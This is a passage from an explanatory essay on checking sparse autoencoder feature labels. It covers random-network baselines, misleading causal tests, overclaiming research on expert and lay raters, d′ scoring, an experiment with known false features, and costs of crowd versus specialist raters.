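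This contrast suggests that the random networks' patterns come from their input. Even a random embedding is the same each time its token appears, so a random network turns it into similar activations, and an SAE can learn a latent for that token. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, activation spread over more tokens in later layers, which is consistent with more abstract patterns. They also showed with toy data that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input and may even strengthen it, but they left open which of these effects matters more.

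The first version of the paper concluded that trained and random networks produce similarly interpretable latents. The later version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, concludes more narrowly that average scores can fail to separate the two kinds of network. It adds that this doesn't mean SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models.

A label such as "the word 'the'" can accurately describe a latent from a random network, but it isn't evidence of what training taught the model. Treating it as such evidence is a different mistake from the one with BERT's neuron 221, where a label based on one collection led to wrong predictions on the others. A domain expert might be good at avoiding one of these mistakes and bad at avoiding the other.

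In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the model, fixing either the directions of its latents or their activation patterns at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The language model had been trained, so some of the patterns may have been ones it had learned, but a high interpretability score doesn't show that the SAE's own training was needed to find them.

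### Recurring latents with little effect on behavior

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a stricter working definition, under which a human-interpretable feature must activate reliably when a concept appears in the input, and changing the feature must change that concept in the output. A rater who reads activating examples can check only the first requirement.

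In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that make the language model Gemma 2 start translating when a prompt asks for a translation. They searched in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. To pass, a latent had to activate often and strongly at particular places in the prompt, and switching it off had to shift the model's activations in a consistent direction. In all four settings, 22 latents passed.

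The researchers then doubled each latent's activation or set it to zero on 862 new examples, and measured translation quality with COMET, an automated score. Only one of the 22 latents had the effects expected of a translation feature. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Doubling it also helped in every one of 23 settings with six languages. The other 21 latents had effects that were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction. Doubling one of them lowered the score by almost 20 points in one setting.

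The same procedure in Gemma 3 also found 22 latents, by coincidence, and the researchers again single out one, though the result is less clear-cut. Six of the other 21 also had effects with the expected sign in all eight tests (doubling and removal in four settings), but these effects were mostly smaller. Gemma 3 may therefore have one strong translation latent and several weak ones.

An algorithm selected these latents, so the study doesn't measure how well people reject false patterns. It does show that a pattern can recur across languages and still be a poor guide to what a latent does. A professional translator could correctly observe that all 22 latents are active on requests for translation. But if the translator then labeled them all as translation switches, most of the labels would be wrong, and knowing more languages wouldn't prevent that mistake.

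Causal tests can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes features that seem causal because an intervention on them works through a spurious pathway in the network. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a related case, where an edit changes the model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit. A latent that passes such a test can be useful for controlling the model even if the explanation of how the model normally works is wrong.

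### Why expertise could reduce or increase false alarms

Specialists may be better at rejecting false patterns because they know what is implausible and what is common. If half of a hospital's notes mention high blood pressure, finding it in five notes out of ten is no evidence of a pattern. A physician is more likely than a layperson to know how common such mentions are. A programmer may recognize that ten code samples look alike only because they start with the same standard license text.

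But specialists also know more concepts that could explain a chance grouping. Four passages that mention swollen ankles, breathlessness, a kidney test and a diuretic may look unrelated to a layperson. A physician can link them all to heart failure, even if the latent has nothing to do with that condition. In the medical coding study, acidosis linked a similarly mixed set of words. The latent's effect on the model's predictions supported that link, which the words alone would have supported only weakly.

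A simple calculation shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose each concept a rater knows fits 5% of the sentences in a collection, and the rater sees a pattern whenever a concept fits at least three of ten sentences (Bolukbasi and colleagues also required at least three). A given concept will then produce a pattern in 1.2% of random sets of ten sentences. If the concepts are independent, a rater who considers 20 of them will find a pattern in 21% of random sets, and a rater who considers 100 will find one in 69%.

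Knowing more concepts is mainly a risk for raters who accept loose matches. If a rater requires five of ten sentences to match, even 100 concepts produce a pattern in fewer than 1% of random sets. Specialists might be stricter because they know how often coincidences happen, or looser because they can see connections between distantly related things.

### What psychology experiments suggest

Psychologists have studied a similar mistake, called overclaiming, in which people say they know things that don't exist. These experiments are only indirect evidence about feature rating, because participants judge whether they remember a term, whereas raters have to infer a pattern from examples.

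In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning reported in 2015 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, researchers in one experiment asked 100 people about 15 finance terms, including three made-up ones such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist. Warning people that some terms were fictitious didn't weaken the link between feeling knowledgeable and overclaiming.

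The experiments found the effect for how much people thought they knew, independent of how much they did know, so they don't show that experts are worse at rejecting what is false. The same three researchers later studied actual knowledge in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024). They combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms. Their comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported the same conclusion. They call the protection modest. It was strongest among people who considered themselves experts, who are otherwise the most prone to overclaim.

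Raters with a little training may be the most likely to accept false patterns. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025) describes experiments by Atir and Dunning in which students claimed 56% more knowledge of invented finance terms after a semester of introductory finance. Students in a course on another subject claimed 8% more. One short online lesson about GPS technology also increased claims to know invented GPS terms. The researchers think this is partly because beginners learn enough to guess what an unfamiliar term might mean, then mistake the guess for knowledge.

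Interpretability researchers who work on biology or medicine may learn a field's vocabulary without learning enough to see which explanations are implausible. Someone who has picked up the terms of protein structure from a few hundred latents, for example, might be able to propose a biological explanation for almost anything. The same could be true of crowdworkers after a short tutorial. Apparently no study of feature rating has tested either possibility.

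Other studies of real experts had mixed results. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) covered climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall, but when they chose a wrong answer, they were at least as confident in it as nonexperts were. If that holds for feature labels, an expert's confidence would be a poor guide to whether a particular label is wrong. Neuroscience News' *Are You Sure?* reports a survey in which people who knew more about a topic were almost twice as likely to remember related events that had never happened. This fits the idea that knowledge supplies material for false matches, though remembering events is even less like reading activating examples.

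Pathologists have picked out ink marks and staining faults that a model should ignore, which shows that specialists can recognize familiar artifacts. To tell whether specialists reject false patterns better than other people, a study would need to record how often each group accepts patterns known to be false. No such comparison appears to have been published.

### Separating good judgment from a habit of saying yes

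Such a study needs a score that doesn't reward raters for saying yes to everything. Signal detection theory provides one. The hit rate is the share of real features that a rater accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false features that the rater accepts. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two after a transformation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

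Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. A rater who accepts real and false features equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept 10% or 90% of each.

The numbers in the following example are invented:

| | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Real features accepted | 80% | 90% |
| False features accepted | 50% | 70% |
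| d′ | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 | 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 |
| Share of accepted features that are real, if half of all features are | 62% | 56% |
| Share of accepted features that are real, if a fifth of all features are | 29% | 24% |

These experts recognize more of the real features but are slightly worse at telling real features from false ones. A study that included only real features would show the experts doing better, 90% to 80%. Most studies that ask people to rate latents have this limitation, because they include no latents known to be false.

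In the published results for BERT, d′ depends heavily on which false items are used. The annotators' answers for neurons give a d′ of about 1.4 when the false items are random sentences, but about −0.3, which is within the range of chance, when they are random directions. The answers about the neurons are the same in both cases, so the same annotators could appear to be good judges or unable to tell the difference at all.

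### An experiment with known false features

The missing experiment would give laypeople, method experts and domain experts the same features, without telling them which are false. It would need at least three kinds:

| Kind of feature | How to make it | Does one pattern predict the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Take latents from a trained model whose labels have predicted activation on new text, including near misses | Yes |
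| Shuffled | Combine activating examples from ten different latents, one from each | No, apart from coincidences |
| Random-network | Train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights | Often yes, usually a single token |

Researchers should calculate d′ separately for shuffled and random-network features, because accepting one is a different error from accepting the other. A rater who sees a theme in a shuffled set has found a coincidence, whereas one who says that a random-network latent responds to "the" is correct. For random-network latents, the study would also have to ask something like whether the rater would expect the same pattern in an untrained network. Method experts may do well on that question because they know that single-token latents can appear without training. To test whether they know anything beyond that rule, the study could include real latents that also respond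 to single tokens.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which standard methods found apparent responses to photographs in the brain scan of a dead salmon. Besides fully random networks, the paper proposes two other controls, networks in which only one block of layers is random and partly trained networks. Features from partly trained networks would be a harder test, since only some of the patterns in them are learned.

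When a rater says a feature is real, the answer should count as a hit only if the rater also writes a label that predicts activation on new examples. Otherwise, a rater who sees "heart disease" in a latent for the word "chronic" would get credit for recognizing a real feature. In a forced-choice version, the researchers could borrow a control from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) that replaces the strongly activating reference images with ones that carry almost no information about the feature. Anyone who still scores above 50% must be using something other than an understanding of the feature, such as the weakly activating images on the other side of the screen.

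The material should include both everyday text and specialist text, such as hospital notes. If specialists' knowledge helps them reject false patterns, their false-alarm rate should be lower than the other groups' on hospital notes but not on everyday text. If it mostly helps them rationalize false patterns, their rate should be higher than the other groups' on hospital notes. Both effects could occur in the same study, for example if physicians reject themes that are merely common but accept loose medical connections. The raters' written labels would help distinguish the two effects.

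The overclaiming experiments also suggest that studies should test raters' subject knowledge and ask them to estimate their own expertise, because knowledge and self-rated expertise can have opposite effects. Both measures should come after the ratings, since an easy quiz beforehand can make people feel more expert and accept more. Raters should also see the three kinds of feature in random order and in the same proportions, because how much people overclaim depends on the information around them, according to a summary in OBHDP (2025) of another paper by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning.

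To detect the small difference in the invented example, 0.84 against 0.76, the experiment would need about 9,000 ratings of real features and 9,000 of false ones from each group. A difference of 0.5 would take only about 250 of each. With hits unchanged at 80%, that is the difference between accepting 50% of false features and accepting 31%. Ten raters per group could supply those ratings by judging 25 real and 25 false features each. These figures hold only if the ratings are independent, but the BERT annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, so it would be better to use more raters and give each one fewer features.

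## What each group of raters costs and when the expense is justified

If each group judges 250 real and 250 false features at three minutes a rating, the work takes 25 hours per group. At recent rates, that would cost about $300 for laypeople and about $3,250 for physicians.

The gap was much smaller in the 2020 laboratory comparison of laypeople and neural-network experts, in which Borowski and colleagues paid laypeople €10 an hour and experts €15. But their experts only had to know convolutional networks, and a university with a machine learning group has such people on site.

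### Hourly rates and prices per latent

General crowdworkers earn around $10 to $12 an hour in 2026. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how the brain represents meaning, paid Prolific participants $12. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, paid $10 to Prolific workers with a STEM degree. It paid only $5, which was above the local minimum wage, to undergraduates who checked the mathematics, physics and chemistry. Pay therefore depends on location as well as expertise.

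Specialist rates vary far more. *ORCA* (2026) paid $24 an hour to programmers with five to ten years of experience in data science. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) assumed $30 an hour for chemistry, between the May 2024 median US wages for chemical technicians ($27.78) and chemists (about $40).

In medicine, *MedFabric* (2026) paid $50 to people with biomedical training, and *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) paid $130 to medical experts on Prolific. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid physicians $200 in the United States and $125 elsewhere. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per item, which comes to $130 an hour only if an item takes under two minutes.

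People in these studies labeled text, checked code or graded answers, but did not interpret latents. Their hourly rates probably apply to feature rating too, but the time per item may not. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took an average of 25 minutes to interpret two latents from an image model. For each latent, they worked out the concept from five images, then scored 16 patches in each of ten more. At $12 an hour, one layperson costs $2.50 per latent.

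Simpler tasks are much cheaper. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* reports spending $1,989.06 in 2021 on 24,439 forced-choice trials, including pilots, or about eight cents a trial. The trials took participants more than 81 hours. The researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour, but they paid a fixed sum per task, so the hourly rate depended on how fast people worked. It came to about $12 without reference images and $18 with them.

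In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues spent $0.72 to have crowdworkers check one description against 90 images, with two workers per image.

Automated labels also cost money. In the same study, the AI agent MAIA cost about $65 to describe 100 neurons in one network and $116 in another, so writing a description cost about as much as having the crowd evaluate it. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent and scored about as well as a simpler automated method.

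### When expert time runs out

Hourly rates don't include the work of finding specialists. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, spent four weeks recruiting experts on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. It received 117 proposals, tested 19 candidates, shortlisted seven for interviews and hired five. The experts earned $22 to $35 an hour and took about 20 minutes per claim. The annotation study cost $1,432.20 in total, less than the crowd experiments of 2021, but a crowdsourcing platform can supply workers within hours.

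In the medical coding study, Wu and colleagues say time constraints limited their physician and trainee to 100 trials for most methods, 40 for one and none for another. If a trial takes a minute, the 160 missing trials would have taken each rater less than three hours, or about $350 at $130 an hour, so the raters' availability was probably a bigger obstacle than money. They also give the shortage of licensed physicians as a reason to develop automated substitutes for human ratings.

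Expert panels have stayed small. In *Explanations that Transfer* (November 2026), five medical experts each predicted from written descriptions whether latents would activate on 30 passages, for a total of 150 judgments, which the paper calls small scale. Their pooled answers were right for 27 passages, but with so few passages, the long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The 30 latents came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so a typical latent would probably be harder to predict.

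### How many lay votes equal one expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate the emotions in news headlines and compared the ratings with those of six experts. On average, four workers' pooled ratings agreed with the experts as well as one expert's ratings did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but nine were needed for surprise, and even ten fell slightly short of an expert on fear. All 7,000 ratings cost $2, far below what researchers would pay now.

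Pooling helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each of *n* raters is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability:

sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. For three raters who are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives a majority vote an accuracy of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Five raters reach 84% and nine reach 90%. Nine votes cost nine times as much as one, and the last six raise accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

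The calculation fails when raters share a misconception. Suppose a latent responds to reports that a cancer has spread, and many of its activating passages mention "positive lymph nodes". A physician knows that "positive" means the nodes contain cancer cells, but a layperson may take it as good news and reject the correct label. If every layperson makes that mistake, asking nine of them instead of one will not correct it.

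Now suppose that such misconceptions affect a fifth of the latents, and that laypeople are each right 87.5% of the time on the rest. A single layperson is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but extra votes help much less:

| Votes per latent | All errors independent | Shared misconception on a fifth of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
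| No limit | 100% | 80% |

With three votes, the two cases look almost the same. Adding more votes removes the independent errors but leaves the shared ones, so accuracy can't rise above 80%. Bayesian aggregation has the same limit if its formula treats the errors as independent.

Another way of counting votes, called "surprisingly popular," can sometimes correct a mistake that most voters share. Voters also predict how others will vote, and the method picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. MIT News reported in 2017 that this method made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority votes on questions that included general knowledge and dermatologists' diagnoses. It works only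 if some voters know the answer, so it might correct the lymph node label if the crowdworkers included a few nurses.

Experts can share mistakes too. In one of the tasks Snow and colleagues used, workers had to decide which meaning of "president" applied in a sentence. The experts had labeled the Egyptian president in one sentence as the head of a company, and the workers correctly voted nine to one against that label.

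### A budget for 1,000 latents

Suppose a team has 1,000 labels for latents of a medical language model and wants to know which are correct. A rater reads a label and ten short passages, then accepts or rejects the label. The prices and times are assumptions:

- A judgment takes three minutes, whoever makes it.
- Crowdworkers earn $12 an hour, or $0.60 per judgment, and three of them judge each latent.
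- Specialists earn $130 an hour, or $6.50 per judgment, and one of them judges each latent they receive.
- Platform fees and recruitment cost nothing.

The calculation also assumes that specialists are always right, which is generous, since *ProMedical* needed a third, senior physician to settle disagreements between its experts. For the crowd, the calculation uses the same model as the table of votes, but with two versions of the material, one in which shared misconceptions affect 2% of the latents and one in which they affect 20%.

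In the staged plan, three crowdworkers judge every latent. A specialist then judges each latent where the crowdworkers split two to one, plus a random sample of 100 where all three agreed.

| Plan | Cost | Specialist hours | Wrong verdicts left, 2% misconceptions | Wrong verdicts left, 20% misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd for all | $1,800 | 0 | 62 | 234 |
| Specialists for all | $6,500 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
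| Crowd first, then specialists | About $4,540 with 2%, $4,160 with 20% | 21 or 18 | 19 | 174 |

When misconceptions are rare, the staged plan removes more than two thirds of crowdworkers' errors and costs 30% less than using specialists for everything. When misconceptions are common, the plan saves slightly more money but leaves 174 wrong verdicts.

Screening latents with crowdworkers saves less than one might expect from the difference in hourly rates, because the crowd's three votes cost $1.80 per latent. Screening saves money only if specialists can then skip more than 28% of the latents, or 72% if the specialists are paid $50 an hour.

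Screening by crowdworkers never saves money when specialists charge less than $36 an hour, because three crowdworkers at $12 cost as much as one specialist at $36. The programmers in *ORCA* and the medical experts hired through Upwork all cost less than that, and the assumed rate for chemistry is also lower. A team that can recruit such people should usually have them judge everything.

All of these figures scale with the time spent per latent. At 12.5 minutes each, as in the image study, having specialists rate all 1,000 latents would take 208 hours and cost about $27,000.

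### Why some unanimous verdicts need checking

The random sample is worth its $650 because raters who share a misconception will agree with each other. Specialists who reviewed only the split votes would never see the resulting errors.

When the three crowdworkers have misconceptions about 20% of the latents, they agree on about 738 latents, and about 202 of those verdicts are wrong. They split on about 262, where the majority is wrong only 33 times. A team that reviewed every split would correct 33 of the roughly 235 errors and might reasonably but wrongly believe that the remaining labels were correct.

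The sample would reveal the problem, because about 27 of the 100 unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with about three if misconceptions affected only 2% of the latents. Allowing for sampling error, 27 errors would put the true error rate between 19% and 36%.

This also shows which latents a specialist should check next. In both versions, 12.5% of the split verdicts are wrong. If only 3% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, a specialist finds more errors per hour by checking the splits. If 27% are wrong, a specialist finds more than twice as many errors per hour among the latents on which the crowd agreed, and the team should probably send all of those latents to specialists.

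The sample has to be random for its error rate to apply to the verdicts nobody checked. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, make a similar point about checking language models' answers. Checking mostly the answers a model is unsure of underrepresents its confident mistakes. Their remedy is to sample at random within each confidence group, then weight each group's accuracy by its size. The same calculation works for split and unanimous votes:

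overall accuracy = share split × accuracy on splits + share unanimous × accuracy on unanimous votes

With common misconceptions, this gives 0.26 × 0.875 + 0.74 × 0.73 = 0.77, the crowd's true accuracy. An unweighted average over the reviewed latents would give 83%, because the splits make up most of the review but only a quarter of all latents.

A team that replaced the crowd with a language model would still need human labels to measure the model's error rates. In the same study, using a language model as a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on one benchmark and in none on another. That calculation assumed the model's judgments were free and unlimited, so real savings would be smaller.

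*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies how to divide a budget between a cheap, less accurate rater and an expensive, more accurate one. The benefit of using both depends partly on whether the cheap rater's errors are concentrated in certain items. Disagreement among crowdworkers helps in choosing which items specialists should rate only if it occurs on the items crowdworkers tend to get wrong.

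### When to pay for a specialist

A specialist's judgment is worth buying when it prevents more expected loss than it costs:

chance that the crowd's verdict is wrong × cost of a wrong label > price of the judgment

At $6.50 per judgment, a split vote is worth checking if a wrong label would cost more than $52. For a unanimous vote, the threshold is about $200 when misconceptions are rare and $24 when they are common.

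The chance of a wrong verdict depends mainly on whether laypeople can recognize the items. The team can measure this chance with a small pilot before committing to a plan. Having both groups judge the same 50 latents would cost $415 at the assumed rates. The crowd's majority would be wrong on about three of them if misconceptions were rare and about 12 if they were common. There is little reason to expect the higher number for dogs, vehicles and ordinary English. There is more reason to expect it for hospital notes and protein sequences, and Oikarinen and colleagues say that descriptions in a specific domain may require expert raters.

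Specialists are also needed less when a computer can check raters' answers, as it can when raters use a label to predict activations. If laypeople can use the label to predict activations correctly, including on near misses, a specialist doesn't need to approve it as a description of what activates the latent. If their predictions fail, either the label is wrong or they didn't understand it, and a specialist can tell which. A team could therefore have a language model write all 1,000 labels, test them this way, and pay specialists to examine only the failures. A specialist would still have to judge whether a latent matters clinically.

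The cost of a wrong label depends on how the label is used. Cheap ratings are usually enough for comparing two SAEs, but a label that guides someone's next experiment can justify paying a specialist. At $40 an hour, a chemist's 40-hour week costs $1,600 in wages. If a wrong label would waste that week, even a 3% chance of error means an expected loss of about $50, more than seven times the price of the specialist's judgment.
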